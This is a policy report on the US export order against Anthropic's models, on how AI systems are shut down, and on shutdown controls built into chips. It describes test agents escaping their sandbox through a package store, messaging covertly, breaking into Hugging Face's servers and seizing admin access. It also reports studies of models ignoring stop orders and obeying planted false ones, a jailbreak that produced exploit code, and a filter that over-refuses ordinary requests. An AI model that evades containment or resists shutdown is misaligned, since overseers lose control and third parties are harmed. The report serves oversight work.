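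The letter of 26 June solved the problem differently, by lifting the licence requirement for listed organisations and "their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. A company can check a name against a list in seconds. Officials might have started with a list if they had asked Anthropic's engineers what the company could enforce before writing the first letter.

The nationality test also had little to do with the reported danger. A method of getting past Fable 5's safeguards would work as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, but the American would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to obey the order exactly.

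### The dispute over the weakness

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its compute. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to US officials.

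The government did not publicly explain its reasons when it issued the order. The fullest defence came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

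Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing special. In its tests, several less capable models found the same weaknesses, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners denied them very little. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other researchers could repeat the comparison. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

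Part of the disagreement was over what should count as dangerous. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two standards. Under one, officials restrict a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do. Under the other, a sensitive capability is enough to justify restricting it, even if other models have the same capability. Hoefer takes the broader standard seriously because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

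That argument is strong for a model with hacking skills that no other model has, which Anthropic claimed for Mythos 5, but weak for a task that older models on public sale can do. A cautious official might still have reasoned that a small weakness found within three days of launch made a bigger one likely, and wanted a pause to look for it. Anthropic acknowledges that someone will probably find a broad jailbreak eventually. But the same worry would apply to other companies' models, and Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict those with comparable hacking abilities.

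The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the underlying model with fewer safeguards. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That fear would better explain a ban on foreign access, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic denied that the government had ever raised the issue.

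Anthropic trained a new filter and said it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government then lifted the controls. Sacks's supporters could say this proved that the weakness was real and the pressure worked, while Anthropic could say it had made a small concession to end an unnecessary ban. The company reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the center did find that of the old safeguards, the case for an emergency order was weak.

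### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the export rules. It can change them by publishing a new rule, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular buyers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national.

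Lutnick cited two provisions. The first lets officials require a licence when they see an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military's intelligence service. It applies only to a fixed group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet the order also covered Canadians and identified no military use. The second provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, so it supports a worldwide order somewhat better.

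The government also needed an export to control, and it could have argued for one in three ways. The weights are the clearest case. Under a rule on "deemed exports", sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country, so giving a foreign national the weights would probably qualify. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the safeguards.

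Some of the answers users receive from a model might contain controlled information, such as instructions for building an attack tool. Rozenshtein thinks the rules arguably cover such answers. That reading would support a control on dangerous answers, but Lutnick's order covered the models themselves.

Most users had only access, which is the hardest of the three to call an export. The Harvard Law Review essay compares it to cloud computing, which the bureau has treated as a service outside its rules. The government could respond that access lets a competitor copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The essay answers that the deemed-export rule does not cover giving a foreigner a finished piece of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like its source code.

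The House also appeared to see a gap in existing law when it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. The order's legal basis was therefore sound for the weights but doubtful for ordinary use, which was what nearly all of Anthropic's customers cared about.

### Reasons, review and appeal

In his letter, Lutnick cited the laws he was using, described how to request a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report on a copy of the letter. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had provided only verbal evidence of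 the weakness.

Anthropic may have had some informal warning. Sacks described an earlier request to fix the model, and Forecast International cites a Politico report that two senior officials had spoken by phone to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A phone call can persuade a company to act, but without written reasons, Anthropic could not tell exactly what it had to repair, and a judge would have had little to review.

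Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences, so under the rules a company's request for a licence gets more scrutiny than the government's decision to require one. Kessler said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", but when members pressed him on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

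Export law gives a company few ways to challenge an order. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. The bureau's regulations allow appeals to its under secretary within 45 days, but an order stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. If that procedure covers such a letter, Anthropic would have had to ask Kessler, the under secretary, to overrule his own boss. H.R. 9917 would let a company go directly to a federal appeals court.

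Courts can still consider claims that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a California company that builds software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, and that the company had a contractual right to use Fable 5 (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026), so the suit produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful.

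A law written for the purpose could settle these questions in advance. In its analysis of licensing, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that due process requires the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. For example, a statute could state whether a company that has passed a safety review has a right to keep selling its model until officials give reasons for stopping sales.

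Unlike H.R. 9917, which requires an incident, export controls let the government act on Fable 5's capabilities alone. However, they regulate who receives a technology and give officials no general power to stop a model from running. If a company's agents attacked an American hospital from an American data centre, a ban on foreign users would not stop the attack. The order to Anthropic did not mention halting training or keeping the models away from US citizens.

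The government has since used the episode as leverage. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers could let officials examine new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute requires such approval, but developers might reasonably seek it after this episode.

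Anthropic did not object in principle to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When members of both parties questioned Kessler about the lack of general rules, he replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A company planning a release would probably prefer a published standard to guessing what might prompt another letter.

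### What customers lost

Legion's complaint is the most detailed public account of harm to a customer. The company's developers include Canadians working from Canada, who lost access to Fable 5. Legion said in a filing that it had "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously", as quoted in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

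Legion also called the damage "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. That claim is harder to accept, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models. Legion also planned to ask for an emergency order, which gave it a strong reason to describe the harm in the strongest terms.

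Other customers may have lost a model they had not chosen. Greenberg Traurig warned that some business software automatically adopts a supplier's newest model. It advised firms to search their internal tools, customer systems and agents for anything that depended on Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Moving to another model can require new checks on data handling and contracts, so even a firm with a substitute ready might face several days' work.

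The order's effects continued after Fable 5 returned with a new filter, although Anthropic chose the filter's design. Anthropic conceded that the filter flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, which then went to the less capable Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model worse than before and complained that it refused basic biology questions.

These losses look modest for a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but customers had hardly begun to rely on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year could have done far more damage.

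### Other US powers that might reach AI services

Lawyers were looking for ways to control AI under existing law well before June. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) ranked export controls among the most promising options, but concluded that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information from companies and direct industry to meet defence needs. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order, since revoked, to require developers to report on their testing of AI models. Congress designed the Act mainly to get goods produced, so it is an awkward basis for stopping a service. According to a separate analysis in Lawfare, the Act is unlikely to support a stable system of government review.

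The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so it may suit a remotely hosted model better than export law does. But the act does not cover purely domestic use, and it bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

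The wording of section 606(c) of the Communications Act comes closest to a kill switch. It lets the president shut down radio stations and devices that emit radio waves in a national emergency. Most electronic equipment emits them, so a determined administration could claim that the section covers a data centre. The Institute for Law & AI ranked it among the less promising options, and Lawfare expects that courts would reject such a stretched reading.

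The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. Deletion is more permanent than a shutdown, but the order came at the end of an investigation, so this remedy would be little use in an emergency.

The government can also stop buying from a company. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. In August a federal judge in California found that officials had acted illegally, to make "a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). But in a separate, narrower case in September, a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in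 citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

The California ruling gives some support to the suspicion that the June export order was also a punishment, but the ruling concerned the February designation. The June order followed a warning from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and had little reason to want it punished. The designation was also much weaker than the June order, because it restricted only the Pentagon and its partners, and everyone else could keep using Claude.

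## Carrying out a shutdown in software and data centres

The US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5, according to an Axios report cited in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal scholar's study of how societies stop dangerous machines. The deadline was short, but Anthropic knew from the start what it had to stop.

Shutting down a system after an accident takes several steps. Someone has to notice the problem, trace it to a particular system and decide what to do. Engineers then restrict accounts and permissions, stop the model's inference or training, cut its network connections and save the evidence. Customers who depend on the model move to a substitute. Finally, someone checks that everything has stopped and decides when the system can restart.

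### From the alarm to the decision

How much harm a system does before it stops depends largely on the total delay:

Total delay = detection time + attribution time + decision time + execution time

Detection time runs from the first harmful act to the alarm. Attribution time is how long it takes to find out which system is responsible. Decision time ends when someone gives the instruction to stop, and execution time ends when the system has stopped.

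OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives enough dates to estimate these times.

| Stage | Dates in July 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | From the first leak of Hugging Face's confidential data (11 July) to OpenAI's alert (19 July) | 8 days |
| Attribution | From the alert to the link with Hugging Face (20 July) | About 1 day |
| Decision and first stop | OpenAI halted the active test runs soon after the alert | Overlapped with attribution |
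| Last stop | From the link with Hugging Face to the shutdown of the last known copy in the model family (29 July) | 9 days |

OpenAI learned that it was responsible nine days after the attack began and seven days after it ended. If halting the test runs had then taken six hours, the total delay from the start of the attack would have been 222 hours, and an instant shutdown switch would have shortened it by less than 3%.

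By then Hugging Face had already ended the attack, two days after detecting it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face didn't need to know who the attacker was to close the security hole and revoke the stolen credentials.

OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

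The time taken to decide mattered more than the table suggests. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its internal network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using an internal store of software packages as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

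A halt that day might only have delayed the problem. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the package store offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It launched a rebuilt version on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it less than two days later.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. On 11 July, a pause after an hour would have come too late to prevent the theft of Hugging Face's credentials, which appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first leak. But it would have stopped the agents more than ten hours before they first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers. Based on its own reconstruction, OpenAI believes its current monitors would have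 raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

A rule like this works only if people follow it. In its lawsuit, California alleges a two-hour delay in stopping a training run on 20 September, weeks after OpenAI published the rule. OpenAI said in its August report that it was working on software to end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert.

### Slowing, restricting or stopping everything

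An operator usually has to act before it knows whether an alarm is real. Let p be the probability that it is real, H the harm that stopping would prevent, and C the loss that stopping would cause. Stopping is worthwhile on average if p × H > C, or equivalently if p > C/H.

Suppose a one-hour pause would prevent $10 million of harm if the alarm is real. Pausing a training run on 20,000 chips that rent for $2 per chip-hour costs about $40,000 an hour, so the pause is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.4% chance that the alarm is real. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue would lose about $7.4 million an hour by stopping everything it sells, so it would need to be at least 74% sure that the alarm is real, even ignoring its customers' losses. Suspending one account costs hardly anything, so weak evidence is enough to justify it.

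H is hard to estimate, especially for an agent that could do irreversible damage. Still, the calculation is a good argument for a graduated response, in which the operator matches the measure to the danger. It also suggests that training and test runs should have the most sensitive triggers, because no customers depend on those runs.

Slowing a service helps when the harm grows with the number of requests, as with password guessing. The Hugging Face agents took under 13 hours to get from one compromised program to administrator control of several clusters. At a tenth of the speed, they would have needed more than five days, if the model's speed was the limiting factor. Slowing a service does little to stop a user from getting instructions for making a toxin, because the user needs them only once.

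Disabling one capability works if the operator can separate the dangerous part from the rest. For example, the operator could remove an agent's internet access but still let it edit documents. But the operator has to be right about what the agent can still reach. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through the package store.

Returning to an earlier model is the best choice when a new release has introduced a fault. Users get somewhat worse answers but keep the service. Going back won't help if the earlier model has the same fault or if the fault lies in the permissions the operator gave both versions. The operator also needs enough machines ready to run the earlier model.

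A complete stop is better when the operator can't tell which copies are affected, when the harm would be quick and permanent, or when agents may control the tools needed for a more limited response. OpenAI began by taking one service offline on 5 July, which in hindsight was too limited a first step, and escalated until it stopped all training and inference of the research model on 25 July.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a framework for responses of this kind, covering preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. It lists potential harm to the company among the reasons a company might hold back. The draft AI Kill Switch Act published by the U.S. House of Representatives also uses the term "deployment-corrections" for its optional graduated measures.

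Some of the necessary procedures already exist. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing models in use, checks Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI for four measures: limiting the rate of requests, suspending a customer, retiring a version and closing the whole platform. Each provider had them only in part. Anthropic's rules for moving from throttling to suspension to termination come close to a graduated response. OpenAI's procedure for retiring a model gives customers notice and time to move, which suits a planned retirement but not an emergency.

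### Stopping the model and the work it started

The quickest way to make an agent harmless is often to take away its permissions. Perez explains that a model only produces text, and an ordinary program has to carry out any action the text describes. If the operator revokes that program's passwords, the agent can still produce a request to send an email, but the program can't send it. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

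Next the operator stops the model itself. To stop inference, the operator refuses new requests and ends those in progress. A training run normally saves a copy of the weights at intervals, so stopping it loses only the work done since the last copy.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that saved instructions, scheduled tasks and changed settings left by an agent can all set off further activity after it has stopped. In the Hugging Face attack, agents installed a script on the company's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds, and stopping the agents would not by itself have removed it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

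*Safe AI Evaluation* therefore proposes keeping a record of every task an agent starts, stored where agents can't alter it. A separate program would use the record to cancel running and pending tasks, delete schedules and revoke access. If the record is incomplete, the program may have to interrupt unrelated work. The program also can't reach anything outside the operator's control, such as the script on Hugging Face's servers.

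Responders should usually disconnect a compromised machine before they wipe or restart it, because its working memory may hold evidence that a restart would erase. They also need to keep the model's weights in restricted storage, as OpenAI did, so investigators can run the model again under safer conditions.

Who can carry out a shutdown depends on where the model runs. Developers often sell a model through cloud companies as well as directly. If the cloud company holds the customer accounts and runs the machines, the developer has to ask it to act. If the model runs on a customer's dedicated machines, the customer's administrators may be the only people who can stop it.

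| Step | Developer's own service | Several clouds | Customer's dedicated machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect misuse | Developer | Each cloud company sees its own part | Customer |
| Restrict accounts | Developer | The cloud company that holds the account | Customer |
| Stop the model | Developer | Each cloud company | Customer, or the developer if it kept remote control |
| Save records and weights | Developer | Each cloud company, with the developer | Customer |
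| Confirm the stop | Developer, with an outside check | Developer collects proof from every cloud company | Customer reports to the developer |

When an AI system runs on several clouds, shutting it down takes as long as the slowest cloud company takes to act. If three companies take 10 minutes, 20 minutes and six hours, some copies keep running for six hours. If each of five companies has an independent 95% chance of acting within an hour, the chance that all five do is only about 77%. A developer can improve this chance by agreeing in advance with each company whom to call and what proof of identity the company will accept.

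### Cutting the power

Cutting a building's power is a crude way to stop one model, because every other customer with machines there would lose service. Data centres also have backup batteries and generators, which staff would have to turn off too.

A fire at the French company OVHcloud's site in Strasbourg in March 2021 gives an idea of the effect of shutting down data centres. It destroyed one of four data centres and damaged another, but the electricity to all four was cut during the emergency response. The internet research firm Netcraft estimated that 3.6 million websites went offline.

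A power cut erases the machines' working memory, and it doesn't revoke passwords or stop a script running on somebody else's server. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for electrical equipment on machinery, defines three ways to stop a machine: cutting the power immediately, bringing the machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power, and halting it with the power still on. Leaving the power on would suit most AI shutdowns, because the operator could stop the model while preserving the evidence and other users' work.

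Cutting the power makes more sense if the operator refuses an order or if AI agents have taken over the software controls. Even then, staff could first unplug the network cables or turn off only the affected racks.

### Putting the control out of the model's reach

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven models. They found that the models refused, postponed or ignored genuine instructions to stop at overall rates of 0.8% to 3.6%, depending on the kind of task. Even low rates matter when there are many agents. If each of 1,200 agents had a 3.6% chance of carrying on, about 43 would still be running after the instruction.

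An operator therefore shouldn't depend on an agent's cooperation. The operator can ask the agent to save its work and then end the program from outside, whatever the agent replies. Ordinary data-centre software already works this way. Kubernetes, which starts and stops programs across a cluster of machines, signals a program to close and by default kills it if it is still running after 30 seconds.

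An instruction sent as a message has another weakness, because an attacker could send one too. Biyani and colleagues planted false stop requests, which the agents had no way to verify, in files the agents had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the more obedient models when the request was genuine, stopped in 26 of 32 cases. The same trick could disable an agent that a hospital relies on. A control outside the model would not respond to planted text, though the operator would still have to protect it from intruders.

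The operator would also have to protect the shutdown switch from the agents. On 19 July OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over a cluster managed by Kubernetes, the kind of software an operator might use to stop them. A safer switch would have its own accounts, run on separate machines and act on something the agents can't administer, such as the network equipment around the cluster.

### When hospitals, banks and utilities lose a model

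The effect of a shutdown depends on what the model was doing. Suppose a hospital's model drafts 600 discharge letters a day, and a doctor needs two minutes to check each draft but 12 minutes to write a letter from scratch. Without the model, the hospital needs another 100 hours of doctors' time every day. Some letters could wait, but a model that picks out the most urgent scans would need an immediate replacement. A bank might have to hold payments that a model normally screens for fraud. An electricity company could return to its older control software if it still had people who knew how to use it.

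Such a failure can spread widely, as it did in July 2024 when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. A hosted model would be easier to restore because the developer could turn it back on centrally, though its customers would still have a backlog to clear.

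ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* collects security companies' advice on continuity plans. The companies recommend that organisations list where they use AI models, which suppliers and data those models depend on, and what will replace them in the most important work. Smaller companies are at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same frontier models. The advice is sensible, although the firms giving it sell security products.

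A replacement from the same developer or cloud company might stop at the same time as the original. A rival's model might be overloaded if thousands of customers switched to it within an hour. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines. Most hospitals couldn't run a frontier model on their own machines, but they might be able to run a smaller one for a few essential tasks.

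Some laws already require organisations to plan for disruption to their technology. US health privacy rules require hospitals to plan how they will keep critical processes going when an emergency damages systems that hold patient data. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to test their technology continuity plans at least once a year and to have a way of leaving suppliers that support critical functions. Neither set of rules was written for AI shutdowns, and organisations cannot plan for the loss of AI systems they don't know they depend on.

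PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, told the British Parliament that operators would have an incentive to keep a compromised system running unless they were required to have a fallback. The argument is strong because a hospital with a working fallback loses less when it turns a model off, so it can justify acting on a weaker warning.

### Confirming the stop and restarting

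An operator may believe it has stopped every copy of a model when it has stopped only the ones on its list. By 23 July OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family. They later found another copy with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. A reliable check would use evidence beyond the list, such as network traffic, chip use and passwords that still work.

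Before restarting, the operator should know what went wrong and have tested the repair. OpenAI's restart in early July did not meet that standard, because agents soon found another way through the package store. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed each kind of work separately and let it resume only with tighter network limits and monitoring.

Anthropic's models also came back in stages. Perez notes that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect how to bring systems back. Of the 40 AI governance instruments he surveyed, only seven had binding requirements to stop, and none fully set out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

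### Drills and experience from other industries

There is little evidence that operators can reliably stop AI systems. Perez used two language models to classify reports in a public database of AI incidents and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 cases. This figure probably overstates the problem, since a system that an operator stops before it does harm may never enter the database. When the system was an agent or did physical harm, the missing element was usually the technical means to stop it. Perez also found no frontier developer whose safety framework provided for halting a model that was already running.

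Organisations that use AI agents seem little better prepared. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells products for managing such risks, and the survey was not about frontier developers.

A working stop button doesn't guarantee that anyone will press it. In February 2026 a man was trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without using the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Anyone there had the authority to stop the escalator, and the danger was much easier to see than that of an AI agent scanning a network.

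Trained staff at the share-trading firm Knight Capital reacted badly to a software failure on 1 August 2012. A mistake in installing new software caused the firm's systems to send millions of unintended orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working correctly. The trading lasted about 45 minutes and cost Knight more than $460 million.

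Stock exchanges avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance when to stop. American exchanges suspend trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. Traders know the trigger, the length of the halt and how trading will restart. AI operators could copy the fixed time limits, but they have no public number as clear as a share index to use as a trigger.

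A badly chosen trigger can also make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a similar rule for halting stock trading and abandoned it after four trading days, two of which had ended early. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt.

AI companies could learn more from their shutdown drills by starting them with an unannounced false alarm at a weekend, when the Hugging Face break-in began. The company would time how long its staff took to find the right system, reach someone with the authority to stop it, and get confirmation from every cloud company running a copy. A drill that starts when an engineer triggers the shutdown measures only how long the shutdown takes to carry out, which made little difference in the Hugging Face case.

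## Controls built into AI chips

A shutdown order has little effect if the operator ignores it or if smugglers have moved the machines to a country where nobody will enforce it. Engineers have therefore proposed building controls into the chips. These controls, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, are functions of a chip or its firmware (its built-in software) that report on, limit or stop the chip's use.

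As of December 2026, some AI chips could report information about themselves, but no manufacturer was known to have built in an off-switch for governments. Sharma (2026), in the newspaper column *'Kill switch'*, found no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting that it had remotely disabled a customer's chip for breaking export rules. The headline of Lacsina (2026), *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue*, can mislead, because the article describes Sentry, a security platform that quarantines agents when they cross a boundary but doesn't disable the chip.

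Ansari rates such mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term (engineers know how to build them), requires R&D (plausible, but without a working prototype) and speculative. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chip companies may be further along in secret.

| Mechanism | What goes in | What comes out | What existed in December 2026 | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
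|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A timed signal from a server | A maximum distance from that server | Commercial service, unproven against cheating | Near-term |
| Attestation | A request for a report | A signed report that passes or fails | Commercial service for a chip's identity and firmware | Near-term; R&D for reports on what a chip computes |
| Link limits | Data for another chip | Fast transfer inside an approved group, slow outside it | Designs on paper | Speculative |
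| Operating licence in firmware | A signed, expiring permission | Normal work, or a slowdown or stop | Designs on paper that reuse existing parts | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switch | Permissions for thousands of circuits | A working chip or a useless one | Design on paper | Requires R&D |
| Dynamic slowing | A command to slow down | The same AI work at lower speed | Computer simulation | Remote slowing in general requires R&D |

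### Finding out where a chip is

Location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with its own key, and the landmark measures how long the reply took. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after five milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometres. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away.

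A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a congested network also adds delay. The method can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't prove that it is somewhere forbidden. Using several landmarks helps catch mistakes. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test that got 169 replies from public measurement points. One reply was physically impossible because the measurement point's operator had registered the wrong location, and comparing it with the others exposed the error.

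The check works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it can't cover chips in crates or warehouses. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari gives a total below $1 million over several years, although both rely on the same 2024 study. Even the higher figure is small for a company of Nvidia's size.

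Engineers have demonstrated a basic version of location verification on Nvidia's H100 chip. Some companies already track their own hardware. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet tracks the AI chips in its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia offers customers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. An Nvidia official said its location estimate would be about as good as those of other internet services, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

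The service was optional for customers at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use it, and that it already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Location verification is therefore the most advanced of the controls in the table. But it may not work against owners who try to hide their chips, even if it works for customers who want to monitor theirs.

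The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory for exported chips, but it would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong country, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

### A chip's signed report about itself

Attestation lets an outsider check whether a chip is genuine and whether anyone has altered its firmware. In the version Nvidia describes, a program on the customer's server requests measurements of the chip's firmware and settings. The chip signs them, and Nvidia's verification service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. Customers can run the check daily or whenever they like.

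Fleet Intelligence offers this check only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. But Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* explains that a single chip from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, can produce the same kind of report by the same process. Many chips already in use could therefore be identified this way if their owners agreed.

A passing report does not show what the chip is computing. A chip processing hospital scans and a chip running an escaped agent could return identical reports. To enforce a limit on training, a regulator would need a trustworthy record of the computation itself, which is much harder to get. The H100 has counters that record how many operations it performs, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a control that an owner might try to defeat.

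A more ambitious design, FlexHEG, would put a second processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. Everything into or out of the chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations, record which data a developer used for training, and enforce a licence. Nobody has built one, and its designers have not published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip. Reports on large training runs also have to cover hundreds or thousands of chips at once, and according to Ansari, the technology available in April 2026 could not do this.

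Both attestation and location checks depend on the key stored in the chip. If thieves extracted it, another machine could answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. They had the parts of each chip race to update a shared counter and recorded the order in which they succeeded, which varies from chip to chip. In 480 runs on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time.

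Twenty-four chips is a very small test for a method that would have to tell millions apart, and Tee and Happel have yet to show that the fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages or heats up. Timing is also a difficulty because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of just 1%, or 29 milliseconds, would add about 2,900 kilometres to the uncertainty about the chip's location.

### Limits on links between chips

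Developers train frontier models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates to the weights. A limit on the links between chips would let each chip communicate at full speed within an approved group but only slowly with chips outside it. One proposal would keep communication with chips outside the group below one gigabyte per second. Owners could still use each group for smaller jobs but would struggle to combine many groups into one large training system.

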